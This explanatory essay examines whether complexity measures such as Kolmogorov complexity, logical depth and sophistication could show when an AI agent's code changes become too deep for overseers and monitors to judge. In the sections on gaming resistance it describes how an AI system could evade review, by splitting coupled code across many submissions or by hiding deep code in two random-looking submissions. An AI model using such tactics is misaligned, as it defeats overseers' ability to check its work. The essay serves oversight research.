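# Measuring When AI Behavior Becomes Too Deep for Overseers to Follow

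## What is the difference between long behavior and deep behavior?

Long behavior can be hard to supervise because an AI system produces more than anyone has time to read. Deep behavior can be hard to supervise even when someone reads all of it carefully, because its safety depends on so many interacting steps that the reader may be unable to do the reasoning needed to decide whether to accept it. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed measures of complexity that bear on this difference, including Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth and sophistication. AI researchers have recently added measures of the reasoning that a model does without writing it down. If one of these measures tracked depth and ignored length, overseers might be able to use it to detect that supervision was about to fail while there was still time to respond.

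### Overseers and what they read

An overseer is the person, AI monitor or combination of both that must judge whether an AI system's behavior is acceptable. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In everyday use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

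Scalable oversight methods aim to let weaker overseers judge stronger AI systems reliably, often with AI help. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two definitions: making effective use of limited amounts of human oversight (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and supervising systems that may outperform people at the relevant skills (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). The first concerns a shortage of time, which is a problem of length, and the second a shortage of skill, which is at least partly a problem of depth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concedes that the usual proposals, such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power or having two strong systems debate in front of it, might not scale to superhuman systems.

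Bodkin and colleagues expect length to become a problem for overseers before depth does. They examined code submissions in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell by roughly half. This suggests that reviewers checked the code less closely, though the comment rate could also have fallen because the code was cleaner. Comment counts also can't show whether reviewers could have followed the lines they skipped.

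The chain of thought (CoT), the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, gives overseers an unusual source of evidence. A monitor can search it for signs of intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls the method promising, imperfect and possibly fragile. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and written reasoning, a definition close to the one in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). Monitorability appears to be falling. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they grow more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from AISI's pre-deployment tests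 that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

Length is a poor guide to how hard written reasoning is to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, presumably because writing out more steps gives a monitor more to catch. It also found that giving a weak monitor more computing power helped it monitor a strong agent, so difficulty depends on both the behavior and the overseer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the reasoning text carries no information about the output beyond what the prompt already gave, so even an ideal reader gains nothing from it. In the second, the text carries such information, but a monitor of limited capacity fails to extract it. If depth means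 anything for oversight, it concerns the second case.

### Four code changes of equal length

Suppose an AI agent submits four changes to a large program, each 10,000 lines long, and a reviewer must approve or reject each one.

The repeated edit replaces an old function call with a newer one in 10,000 places. Abseil's *Large-Scale Changes* describes changes like this as routine at Google, where the largest have touched millions of references. Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* has senior engineers review the proposal and its documentation before the author sends out possibly thousands of submissions. A reviewer of the repeated edit can likewise check the rule, confirm that a script applied only that rule, and look at a sample.

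The key table holds 10,000 lines of 64 random hexadecimal digits, with a few lines of code to load them. Reading the digits is pointless, because a reviewer can't tell from them whether somebody kept a copy. The reviewer has to inspect the loading code and find out where the keys came from.

The scattered edits are 2,000 unrelated fixes of five lines each. One reviewer spending a minute on each fix would need about 33 hours. Twenty reviewers could split the work and finish in an hour and forty minutes, since no fix affects another.

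The coupled logic consists of 200 functions of 50 lines each that together decide which users may see which records. Each function looks correct alone, but a fault may arise only when two or more of them interact. The functions form 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. Spending a minute on each pair would take about 330 hours, and extra reviewers help less than before, because a reviewer who sees only some of the functions can miss a fault that involves a dozen of them. A clever reviewer might instead find one property that every function preserves, prove that it rules out unauthorized access, and finish in a day, but it is hard to know beforehand whether the reviewer would find it.

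The four changes can be compared on four quantities. They are all the same length, but their shortest descriptions differ enormously in length, as the next calculation shows. The computation behind each change also differs. A script makes the repeated edit in seconds, whereas the coupled logic may be what remains after days of failed attempts that left no trace in the code. Charles Bennett's logical depth, which *Complexity Measures* describes as the running time of the shortest program, is meant to measure this computation. The fourth quantity is the work of judging the change, which is what an overseer cares about.

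That last quantity is the assessment cost, the least work a given overseer needs to reach a correct verdict on a behavior at a stated error rate. The error rate has to cover a mix of safe and unsafe cases. Otherwise an overseer who approved everything would have an assessment cost of zero on every safe change.

### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Claude Shannon's entropy, from 1948, measures the average information in a message from a source whose probabilities are known. If the source emits character *c* with probability *p(c)*, independently each time, the entropy per character is

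$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c).$$

For random hexadecimal digits, each of the sixteen characters has probability 1/16, so H is 4 bits per character. A line of 64 digits carries 256 bits, and the key table carries 2.56 million bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty about which message a source will send, regardless of what each message contains. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however complex the messages are. If the agent tosses a coin to decide between submitting the key table and submitting the coupled logic, the entropy of its choice is one bit, but that number doesn't help the reviewer understand whichever one it submits.

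The Kolmogorov complexity of an individual object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A string of 10,000 ones has a tiny K because a one-line loop prints it. A random string has a K about equal to its own length. Most strings are like this because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in 2<sup>k</sup> has a program more than k bits shorter than itself.

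K seems to depend on the choice of computer or programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain why the dependence is limited. Take the shortest Java program for x and put in front of it a Java compiler written in LISP. The result is a LISP description of x, longer only by the size of the compiler. The argument also works in the other direction, so for any two universal languages

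$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C,$$

where C depends on the languages and not on x. For ever longer strings the constant fades into insignificance. For a single code change it may not. Even a small compiler can take up hundreds of thousands of bits, which is a good deal next to the figures below, so any comparison has to stick to one language throughout.

The reviewer already has the existing program, so K here should be the length of the shortest program that produces the change when given the existing code as input. The figures below are illustrative and assume that an ordinary line of new logic contains about 100 bits of information that can't be predicted from the existing code.

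| Change | Approximate K, given the existing code | What the reviewer must settle | Rough review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated edit | A few thousand bits | Whether the rule is right and the script applied only that rule | An hour |
| Key table | 2.56 million bits | What the loading code does and where the keys came from | An hour or two |
| Scattered edits | 1 million bits | 2,000 separate small questions | 33 hours, easy to divide |
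| Coupled logic | 1 million bits | Whether 200 functions are safe in combination | 330 hours for the pairs alone, unless the reviewer finds a shortcut |

Length gives a four-way tie. K ranks the key table highest, although it is among the easiest to review, and cannot separate the scattered edits from the coupled logic, where the difference matters most. The key table ranks highest because K is, by definition, highest for random sequences, which is why, as *Organized Complexity* (2016) notes, it is sometimes called "random complexity". Switching back to entropy would not help, since the expected value of K for a computable source is roughly the entropy.

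A low K does not guarantee easy review either. If a short search program had generated the coupled logic, the logic's K would be a few thousand bits, like that of the repeated edit. A reviewer who saw only the 10,000 lines of output would still have to work through the same 200 functions.

K does not measure the dependence between parts in the coupled logic, which software engineers have tried to count directly. Briand, Morasca and Basili (1996) separated size from complexity. The combined size of two programs with no elements in common is the sum of their sizes. Complexity, in their sense, comes from relationships between elements, so it is zero where there are none, and the complexity of a whole can exceed the sum of its parts' complexities. If each fix or function counts as one element, the scattered edits have zero complexity, while the coupled logic may have thousands of relationships.

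*A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties* (Beyer and Häring, 2014) gives a small example of dependencies increasing while length stays the same. For each statement, DepDegree counts the earlier assignments that its values may come from. Two four-line fragments score 1 each. Run one after the other, they still total eight lines but score 3, because a condition in the later fragment now depends on two possible assignments in the earlier one.

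This separates the two changes that K could not, but it still describes the code rather than anyone's attempt to understand it. Briand and colleagues treat understandability separately because an added relationship can make a system easier to follow. They cite the inner loop of Shellsort, a sorting method, which some have argued is harder to understand in isolation than as part of the whole algorithm.

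### Six tests for a useful measure

In practice, testers want a measure of depth so they can locate the breakdown point, the level of difficulty at which an overseer's accuracy falls below a threshold set in advance. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a reviewer correctly judges 98% of changes with ten interacting functions, 94% with fifty and 81% with two hundred. The breakdown point then lies between fifty and two hundred functions. Finding it requires a scale of difficulty. One existing scale is the gap in capability between the overseer and the system under oversight. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and colleagues used this gap in 2025 to study how often oversight succeeds. But the gap describes the two parties, so it is the same for the repeated edit and the coupled logic when the same agent and reviewer handle both. A measure of the behavior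 itself would have to pass six tests.

1. It ignores padding and noise. Adding 5,000 lines of random keys to the coupled logic should leave its score about where it was. Length and K both rise.

2. It is relative to an overseer's budget. A reviewer with more time, skill or computing power can judge changes that defeat another reviewer. Supplying the existing code as input lets K reflect what a reviewer already has, but K takes no account of how much thinking the reviewer can afford.

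3. People can estimate it. No program can compute K for every string. If a program of m bits could, a slightly longer one could search for the first string whose K exceeds 100m and print it, which would give that string a description far shorter than its K allows. A compressor such as gzip supplies an upper limit, but in general nobody can tell how far the limit lies above the true value. Keys from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output passes for random, have a tiny K that gzip would never reveal.

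4. It responds to what matters for safety. Ten thousand lines of tangled page-layout code may be deeper than one line that switches off an access log, yet the single line deserves the attention. The score should therefore refer to a particular question, such as whether a change lets anyone see records they should not, and leave out intricacy that has no bearing on the answer.

5. It resists gaming. Once developers reward low scores, a system under training may learn to lower the score without making its work any easier to judge. Against a limit on length, splitting the coupled logic into 200 separate submissions would be enough. Every submission would look small, and the faults would still lie in the combinations.

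6. It predicts real oversight failures. Elaine Weyuker's nine formal properties for measures of program complexity, published in 1988, are a warning here. Beyer and Häring proved that DepDegree satisfies all nine, and they treat such proofs as a minimal requirement that leaves the empirical work still to do. For a depth measure that work means planting faults in changes of equal length, giving them to real overseers, and checking whether the higher-scoring changes are the ones where overseers approve the faults.

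## Does logical depth pick out behavior that took real work to produce?

Kolmogorov complexity ranks a table of random keys above the most intricate program of the same length. In his 1988 paper *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed avoiding this by measuring how long a computer must run to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. An object is logically deep if every such description takes a long time to run.

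### Evidence of a long history

Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* describes an object as deep if it contains internal evidence of a long computation, or of a physical process that a computer would need a long time to simulate. A fossil is deep because only a long evolution plausibly accounts for it. A smashed piece of glass is shallow, even though its fragments fit together along intricate surfaces, because a hammer blow accounts for them. Age alone doesn't make an object deep. An old rock may contain isotopes that reveal when it solidified, but it is shallow if a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly.

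The same is true of an AI agent's work. Suppose the agent spent days on failed attempts before it finished the coupled logic, the 200 interacting functions that determine who may see which records. Those attempts add nothing to the code's depth unless they left some trace in it. Depth measures the least work that could plausibly have produced the code, which may be far less than the agent did.

"Plausibly" here is an appeal to Occam's razor, in which each program that prints x is a hypothesis about where x came from. Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, defends the preference for short programs on the grounds that the chance of a program coming together by accident falls exponentially with its length. Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) treats a program that could be s bits shorter as an explanation with s bits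 of ad hoc assumptions.

### Why the shortest program is not enough

Bennett rejected the obvious definition of depth, the running time of the shortest program, because it is unstable. Suppose the shortest program for x has 5,000 bits and runs for a year, while another has 5,001 bits and finishes in a second. Under that definition, x is a year deep only because the slow program is one bit shorter. A small change to x could make the fast program the shorter one, and so could switching to a different computer, according to the passage quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023).

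A more stable definition lets in every program within b bits of the shortest, where b is the significance level:

$$\mathrm{depth}_b(x) = \min\{\mathrm{time}(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + b\}.$$

Here U is a fixed universal computer, |p| is the length of program p in bits, and time(p) is the number of steps it runs. At b = 1, the example above has a depth of only one second. Raising b can lower the depth but never raise it, because it makes more programs eligible.

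*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives an example of how extra bits save time. A test accepts exactly one string of n bits, and a fixed procedure tries the candidates one by one. Giving the procedure the first λ bits of the answer leaves at most 2<sup>n−λ</sup> candidates. A 40-bit string takes at most about 1.1 trillion tests without a hint, about a million with 20 bits, and one with all 40. Each extra bit halves the maximum number of tests for this procedure, though a cleverer method might be faster.

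According to the passages quoted in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Bennett still objected to how this definition treats multiple programs of the same length. About a thousand programs, each ten bits over the length limit, are together as likely to arise by chance as one program at the limit, yet the formula doesn't count them. He considered two ways to fix this.

One repair weighs all the programs by probability. Feed the computer coin tosses as its program. The chance that it prints x and halts is the algorithmic probability Q(x), and Q<sup>d</sup>(x) is the part of that chance that comes from programs finishing within d steps:

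$$Q(x) = \sum_{U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}, \qquad Q^d(x) = \sum_{U(p)=x,\ \mathrm{time}(p)\le d} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The depth of x is then the smallest d for which Q<sup>d</sup>(x)/Q(x) reaches 2<sup>−b</sup>. With b = 20, fewer than about one in a million of the random programs that print x finish before time d. Bennett compares this to a statistical test in which an observer can reject the hypothesis that x was produced more quickly, because that is less likely than a fair coin landing tails b times in a row.

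Bennett preferred the other repair, which considers how far each program could be compressed. An object is d-deep at significance b if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least b bits. A program that prints the object in fewer than d steps can therefore rule out this depth even if it is much longer than the shortest program, provided it can't be compressed by b bits.

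The two repairs nearly agree. Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2013), in *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, give a proof that runs in both directions. If a program compressible by at most b bits prints x in d steps, then

$$\frac{Q^d(x)}{Q(x)} \ge 2^{-(b + K(b) + c)},$$

where c is a constant and K(b) is the length of the shortest description of the number b, perhaps a dozen bits when b is 100. Conversely, if the ratio is at least 2<sup>−b</sup>, some program that finishes within d steps is compressible by no more than about b bits. Otherwise the compressed versions of the fast programs would by themselves contribute more probability than x has in total. Switching from one version to the other therefore shifts the significance level slightly and leaves the running time alone.

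### From strings of ones to chess endgames

A string of 10,000 ones is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A table of random keys is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than a copy of the table with an instruction to print it, which runs about as fast as the computer can write.

Candidates for deep strings look random but follow from a short rule. Bennett suggests the second million digits of pi, which a small program can print after computing and discarding the first million. Grassberger's example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same simple rule. Automaton number 86, started from a single 1, produces a central column that looks random in long simulations. Computing N bits of that column takes on the order of N<sup>2</sup> operations, or about 100 million for 10,000 bits, and researchers believe there is no shortcut. Nobody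 has proved either string deep, because a proof would have to rule out every fast program of similar length.

Bennett constructed strings that are provably deep. His recipe simulates every computation shorter than 2<sup>N</sup> steps and prints the first N-bit string whose probability from those computations is below 2<sup>−N/2</sup>. Such a string must exist because probabilities sum to at most one, so the N-bit strings can't all reach that threshold. But the recipe is itself a short program for the string, so the string's total probability is fairly high, and nearly all of it must come from slow programs. The string is therefore 2<sup>N</sup>-deep with a significance of almost N/2 bits. Running the recipe would take time doubly exponential in N, so it proves that deep strings exist but is impractical for producing an example.

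A chess endgame table is a more concrete example. For every position with only a few pieces left, it records whether perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. Sunehag uses it to separate depth from complexity. The table has a short description, because the rules of chess and of optimal play determine every entry, but generating it takes extensive computation. A program can start from the checkmates and work backwards to the positions from which a player can force one. Seven different pieces can stand on 64 squares in about 3.1 trillion ways, including illegal positions. A program that stored the finished table would avoid the analysis, but it would be vastly longer than the rules, so it would not count toward the table's depth at any modest significance level.

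Some of this work is just printing the output, since any program that prints trillions of entries needs trillions of steps. A sample of ten thousand entries, spaced evenly through the table, shows the depth better. The sample would fit into about 16,000 bits, and a program that stored those bits could print it instantly, but a short program that started from the rules would presumably have to redo much of the analysis.

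### The slow growth law

Bennett's main theorem about depth is the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

The deterministic case has a short proof. Suppose a fast program p prints x and can be compressed by at most b bits, and a fast program q turns x into y. Running p and then q prints y quickly, so for y to be deep, this combined program would have to be highly compressible. But p can be recovered from any compressed version of the combined program, so the number of bits saved, less the length of q, is roughly a saving on p as well. Since p can be compressed by at most b bits, the combined program can be compressed by little more than b bits plus the length of q. This argument is also why Bennett preferred to define depth by compressibility.

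The law still allows a long q to produce deep output quickly. For example, a program that contains the whole endgame table can print deep samples from it at once, because somebody already did the work when building the table.

A trained language model may likewise emit in seconds an answer that months of training made possible. The slow growth law implies that the answer cannot be much deeper than the model's weights and the prompt combined, but the weights may be about as deep as the training run was long. A short generation time is therefore not evidence that an answer is shallow. Sunehag treats pre-training and building an endgame table as the same kind of advance work, which makes later outputs shallow for whoever has the resulting weights or table.

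Depth thus depends on what the analyst takes as given. A model's answer may be months deep starting from nothing but only seconds deep starting from the weights. Bennett faced a version of this problem when someone asked him about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever a user presses H. He replied that there is no difficulty if the operating system counts as part of the program, and that if it counts as part of the computer, the computer is no longer a simple one. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) treats depth in logical deduction as relative to the premises. Under assumptions about how derivations are written down and simulated, it connects the number of layers of inference between premises and conclusion to the conclusion's logical depth given those premises.

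The log of a run gives an upper bound on depth relative to the weights. As Sunehag notes, a model's weights, inputs, numerical operations and the seed of its pseudorandom sampler fully determine its output. If everything except the seed is given, including any tool results, a 64-bit seed describes the output completely. No description is shorter than zero bits, so at a significance level of 64 bits plus some overhead, the output is no deeper than the run that produced it. An answer generated in three seconds is at most about three seconds deep in this sense. An agent that worked for a week may have produced something a week deep or much shallower. The bound applies to a party that can use the weights as the model does, which a human reviewer can't.

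### Organized code with a long description

Okamoto (2019) compares several measures against a list of criteria in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*. He credits logical depth with giving low values to both very regular and random objects. But it can also give low values to highly organized objects if their organization lies in a long description that a computer can expand quickly.

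The coupled logic is such an object if someone wrote it line by line. Its shortest description is about a million bits long by the earlier estimate, and a program can store those bits and turn them into code almost at once.

| Object | Shortest description | Fast program of similar length | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key table | 2.56 million bits | A stored copy | Low |
| Scattered edits | About 1 million bits | A compressed copy | Low |
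| Coupled logic, written line by line | About 1 million bits | A compressed copy | Low |
| Coupled logic, found by a short search program | A few thousand bits | None known | Probably high |
| Chess endgame table | The rules and a short procedure | None known | Probably high |

The two versions of the coupled logic get opposite scores, although they could be equally hard to review.

Coupling can still affect the depth of handwritten code. Suppose that only one in 2<sup>5000</sup> plausible-looking sets of 200 functions works correctly, and that stating the test for "works correctly" takes 2,000 bits. A program could then list the candidates, discard the failures and identify the right survivor by its position in the list. That would save about 3,000 of the million bits, but the search would take astronomically long. The code would be extremely deep at significance levels well below 3,000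 bits and shallow above that, so whether depth reflected the coupling would depend on the level the analyst chose.

Okamoto proposes an alternative measure, the size of the smallest circuit that reproduces the object. This size is computable, but his proof relies on checking every smaller circuit, which is infeasible for anything as large as a code change.

### How depth fares on the six tests

Logical depth does best on the first test, which is whether a measure ignores padding and noise. Bennett's 2012 essay reports that copying a string, or padding it with zeros or random digits, hardly changes its depth. Adding five thousand lines of random keys to any code would therefore increase its depth by little more than the time needed to write them out.

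Logical depth falls short on the second test, which is whether a measure is relative to an overseer's budget. An analyst can take the overseer's knowledge as given, just as with a model's weights, but the definition doesn't limit how long the overseer may think. Time-bounded complexity does, because it fixes a running time and measures the length of the shortest program that can produce the output within that time.

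Estimation, the third test, is the worst problem because depth is uncomputable. Bennett notes that one can prove a deep object deep, with exponential effort, but cannot in general prove a shallow one shallow. However random a string looks, some small program might print it after running for longer than anyone has waited. Overseers would most like to certify that a change is shallow, so they can spend less time on it, but in general they can't. The bound from a logged run avoids this problem only because the seed is so short.

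A single depth figure is also unsafe to rely on. *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes and colleagues, 2017) proves, for depth defined by compressibility, that raising the significance level by one bit makes the depth of some strings drop sharply. As the strings get longer, the largest such drop grows faster than any computable function, though no faster than the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest running time of any halting program up to a given length. The proof shows that such strings exist, not that ordinary code behaves like this. Still, a depth measured at one significance level guarantees nothing about the depth at the next, so an honest report would give depth at many levels.

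The choice of computer also affects logical depth more than it affects Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett showed that switching machines can change depth by up to a polynomial in the running time, with a small shift in significance. In his illustration, one machine needs t<sup>2</sup> + 4t + 23 steps to simulate what another does in t. A million steps then become about a trillion, so at a billion steps per second, a millisecond becomes about 17 minutes. He also said that strings need to be longer than a few thousand bits for depth to be reasonably robust, so the depth of a one-line change means very little.

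Some researchers avoid uncomputability by replacing the universal computer with weaker models of computation. *Feasible Depth* defines versions of depth for finite-state machines and for polynomial-time computation. In both, trivial and random sequences are shallow and a slow growth law holds. But these results concern infinite sequences, so they don't give a depth for a single code change. The time a real decompressor takes is a cruder substitute, but it can be measured.

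To pass the fourth test, a measure must respond to what matters for safety. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes depth as a measure of the useful information in a string, but the definition doesn't refer to any particular use. Measuring the depth of the safety verdict instead of the code doesn't help, because the verdict is a single bit, "safe" or "unsafe", which a program can store and print immediately. The verdict's logical depth is therefore negligible, however much reasoning a reviewer needs to reach it.

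Logical depth does better on the fifth test, resistance to gaming, in theory than in practice. By the slow growth law, if a simple program can quickly extract deep code from a submission, the submission is deep too, so an AI system cannot hide depth by adding comments or filler. It can, however, hide depth by splitting the submission in two. Bennett combines a deep string with a random string of the same length, writing 0 where their bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result looks as random as the random string, so each is almost certainly shallow, but anyone who has both can quickly recover the deep string. Two submissions that each looked like a harmless key table could together contain the coupled logic. A system could also lower a submission's estimated depth by using structure that the analyst's tools don't detect, since any practical estimate relies on the programs the analyst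 knows.

The sixth test is whether depth predicts real oversight failures. Bennett's theorems are about the work of producing an object and set no minimum on the work of checking it. In Sunehag's search example, finding the 40-bit string can take a trillion tests, but confirming it takes one. The handwritten coupled logic has low depth but needs perhaps hundreds of hours of review.

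## Does sophistication separate structure from noise?

Logical depth gives the handwritten coupled logic a low score because its stored description expands quickly. Sophistication measures how many bits it takes to state an object's regularities, regardless of running time. Intricate access rules should take many bits to state, so sophistication looks like a better fit for this case.

### Two-part descriptions

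In a list of 1,000 account numbers, each number has nine random digits followed by a check digit, which a fixed rule computes from the other nine. A two-part description of the list first states the pattern, "1,000 ten-digit numbers with correct check digits", which is a model of the regularities. It then gives the details that distinguish this list from all the others that fit the pattern, and those details count as noise.

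In the 1970s Andrei Kolmogorov proposed using finite sets as models. Any finite set S that contains x is a model of x. Its complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists every member of S and then halts. Specifying x's position in that list takes another log<sub>2</sub>|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The account numbers have at least three models, shown below with illustrative lengths.

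| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1,000 ten-digit numbers | 100 | 33,219 | 33,319 |
| Any 1,000 ten-digit numbers with correct check digits | 300 | 29,897 | 30,197 |
| This list and no other | 30,200 | 0 | 30,200 |

The first model misses the check-digit rule, so its details waste 3,322 bits on digits that the rule would supply. The other two give descriptions about as short as possible, but the last has copied all the random digits into the model. The sophistication of the list is the size of the smallest model that still allows a near-shortest description, which here is about 300 bits. In general,

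$$\mathrm{soph}_b(x) = \min\{K(S) : x \in S,\ K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + b\},$$

where b is the significance level, as for depth. At b = 100 the list scores about 300 bits. At b = 3,200 the first model also qualifies, and the score drops to 100.

Moshe Koppel, who introduced the name in the 1980s, used programs as models. In the version that Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, give for finite strings, a model is a program p that turns details d into x:

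$$\mathrm{soph}_b(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p,d) = x \text{ for some } d,\ |p| + |d| \le K(x) + b,\ p \text{ halts on every input}\}.$$

For the account numbers, p appends check digits to each nine-digit number it receives. The two forms differ by at most an amount that grows with the logarithm of the length of x.

*Meaningful Information* identifies the requirement that p always halt as the key to a nontrivial split between structure and noise. Without it, p could be a general interpreter for a programming language and d the shortest program for x. The total length would be close to K(x) and the model would have the same small size for every object, so nothing would count as structure. The requirement excludes such an interpreter because some programs run forever.

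Sophistication handles noise well. The set of all strings of a given length takes few bits to describe and is a good model for almost every random string, so the key table has low sophistication even though its Kolmogorov complexity is the highest of the four code changes.

### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd arrived at nearly the same measure by thinking about how a scientist should choose a theory to explain a single set of data. They called it effective complexity. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made the definition precise. A theory is a probability distribution E over possible data, and its total information is

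$$\Sigma(E) = K(E) + H(E),$$

the length of its shortest description plus its entropy. The entropy term penalizes vagueness. A theory that gives equal probability to a billion different laws of physics is short to state but explains little.

A good theory has total information close to K(x) and makes x a typical outcome, meaning that x's probability is not much below 2<sup>−H(E)</sup>. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good theories. For the account numbers, the natural theory gives equal probability to every list with correct check digits. Its entropy is 29,897 bits, and its description is about 300 bits long, the same as the sophistication. Antunes and colleagues cite a proof that effective complexity and sophistication agree in general up to logarithmic terms.

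Gell-Mann and Lloyd also let the analyst add constraints on which theories are allowed. An overseer could use these constraints to specify which regularities matter for safety, but would have to know that beforehand.

### The busy beaver link

Sophistication is measured in bits and logical depth in steps, so comparing them requires a conversion, which the busy beaver function provides. BB(n) is the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits, and it grows faster than any computable function. If someone could compute an upper limit on BB(n), they could determine which n-bit programs halt by running them all for that many steps, since any still running would never stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs halt.

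The inverse function, bb(t), is the length of the shortest program that halts after at least t steps. It is small even when t is enormous. A loop that counts to 2<sup>100</sup> fits into perhaps a few dozen bits, so bb(2<sup>100</sup>) is at most a few dozen.

Antunes and colleagues proved that sophistication and depth agree after this conversion:

$$\mathrm{bb}(\mathrm{depth}_{b+\varepsilon}(x)) \le \mathrm{soph}_b(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{soph}_{b+\varepsilon}(x) \le \mathrm{bb}(\mathrm{depth}_b(x)) + \varepsilon,$$

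where ε is a constant times the logarithm of the length of x.

For the first inequality, suppose a model p produces x from details d. Because p halts on every input, a program can run p on every input of the same length as d and find the longest running time. That program needs only p and the length of d, so it is barely longer than p, and it can run at least as long as p takes to produce x. The depth of x is therefore at most BB of slightly more than |p|.

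For the second, suppose a k-bit program prints x before the slowest halting l-bit program finishes. Run all k-bit programs side by side, list their outputs in order of finishing time, and draw a line across the list whenever an l-bit program halts. There are at most 2<sup>l</sup> lines, and x appears above the last one. The lines divide the list into stretches. The stretch containing x is a finite set, and the number of lines above it identifies it in about l bits. Finding x within a long stretch takes more bits, but long stretches are rarer and so take fewer bits to identify, which keeps the total near k. So x has a near-shortest description with a model of about l bits.

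The second inequality rules out high sophistication for anything that people or machines could make. If a string's sophistication exceeds the logarithmic term by 1,000 bits, its depth is at least BB(1,000). Producing the string would take longer than counting up to a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below, because a program of a few hundred bits can compute that number and count up to it. Ay and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change for effective complexity, where the depth can be arbitrarily small below an explicit threshold but must be astronomical above it.

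Ordinary long computations score very low on this scale. A program that runs as long as the previous section's search through 2<sup>5000</sup> candidates needs only a few dozen bits, so that search permits very little sophistication. High-scoring strings contain answers to the halting problem. One example from Antunes and colleagues is a table that records whether each program shorter than n bits halts.

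*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) gives another reason why real objects have low sophistication. If a short program uses random numbers to produce an output, that output is almost certainly a typical member of S, the set of outputs about as probable as it is, and the program is nearly a complete description of S. The same reasoning applies to a language model if the analyst takes its weights as given, since the sampling procedure is then a short random program. Nearly every output therefore has very low sophistication relative to the weights, whether it is a limerick or an operating system.

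### Chaitin's limit and sudden drops

Even if an AI system produced a highly sophisticated string, nobody could prove it. By Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, any sound system of axioms has a limit L such that it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, for much the same reason that no program can compute K. If such a proof existed, a program containing only the axioms and the number L could search for it and print x. For large enough L, that program would be shorter than L bits, which contradicts K(x) > L.

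The limit also applies to sophistication. As Aaronson and colleagues note, sophistication cannot exceed K(x) by more than a constant, because the set containing only x is always an eligible model. A proof that x is highly sophisticated would therefore also prove that K(x) is high. L depends on the axioms, but for ordinary mathematics it is probably thousands of bits, far below the million or so in the coupled logic. A long enough calculation can, however, prove that a deep object is deep.

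Sophistication is also hard to estimate. The analyst has to search over models and ways to specify x within each model at the same time, and whether a model qualifies depends on K(x), which is uncomputable.

The significance level causes further trouble. Antunes and colleagues proved that for some strings a small increase in b cuts the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length, which for a million-bit string would be 750,000 bits. *m-sophistication* (2010) cites a proposed repair called coarse sophistication, which adds b to the score as a penalty and takes the smallest sum:

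$$\mathrm{csoph}(x) = \min_b\{\mathrm{soph}_b(x) + b\}.$$

This removes the need to choose b, but Antunes and colleagues point out that the result may still change drastically if the analyst weights the penalty slightly differently.

### How arbitrary is the split?

*Two problems for sophistication* (Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, 2015) argues that no adjustment of this kind will work, because the division between structure and noise depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters each model's size by at most a constant, as it does Kolmogorov complexity, but that can be enough to move a model across the cutoff. Sophistication then jumps to the size of the smallest model that now qualifies, which could be anything from almost zero to K(x).

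For example, in a language where the check-digit rule for the account numbers took 4,000 bits to state, the rule would add more bits than the 3,322 it saves. The best small model would then be "any 1,000 ten-digit numbers", and the check digits would count as noise.

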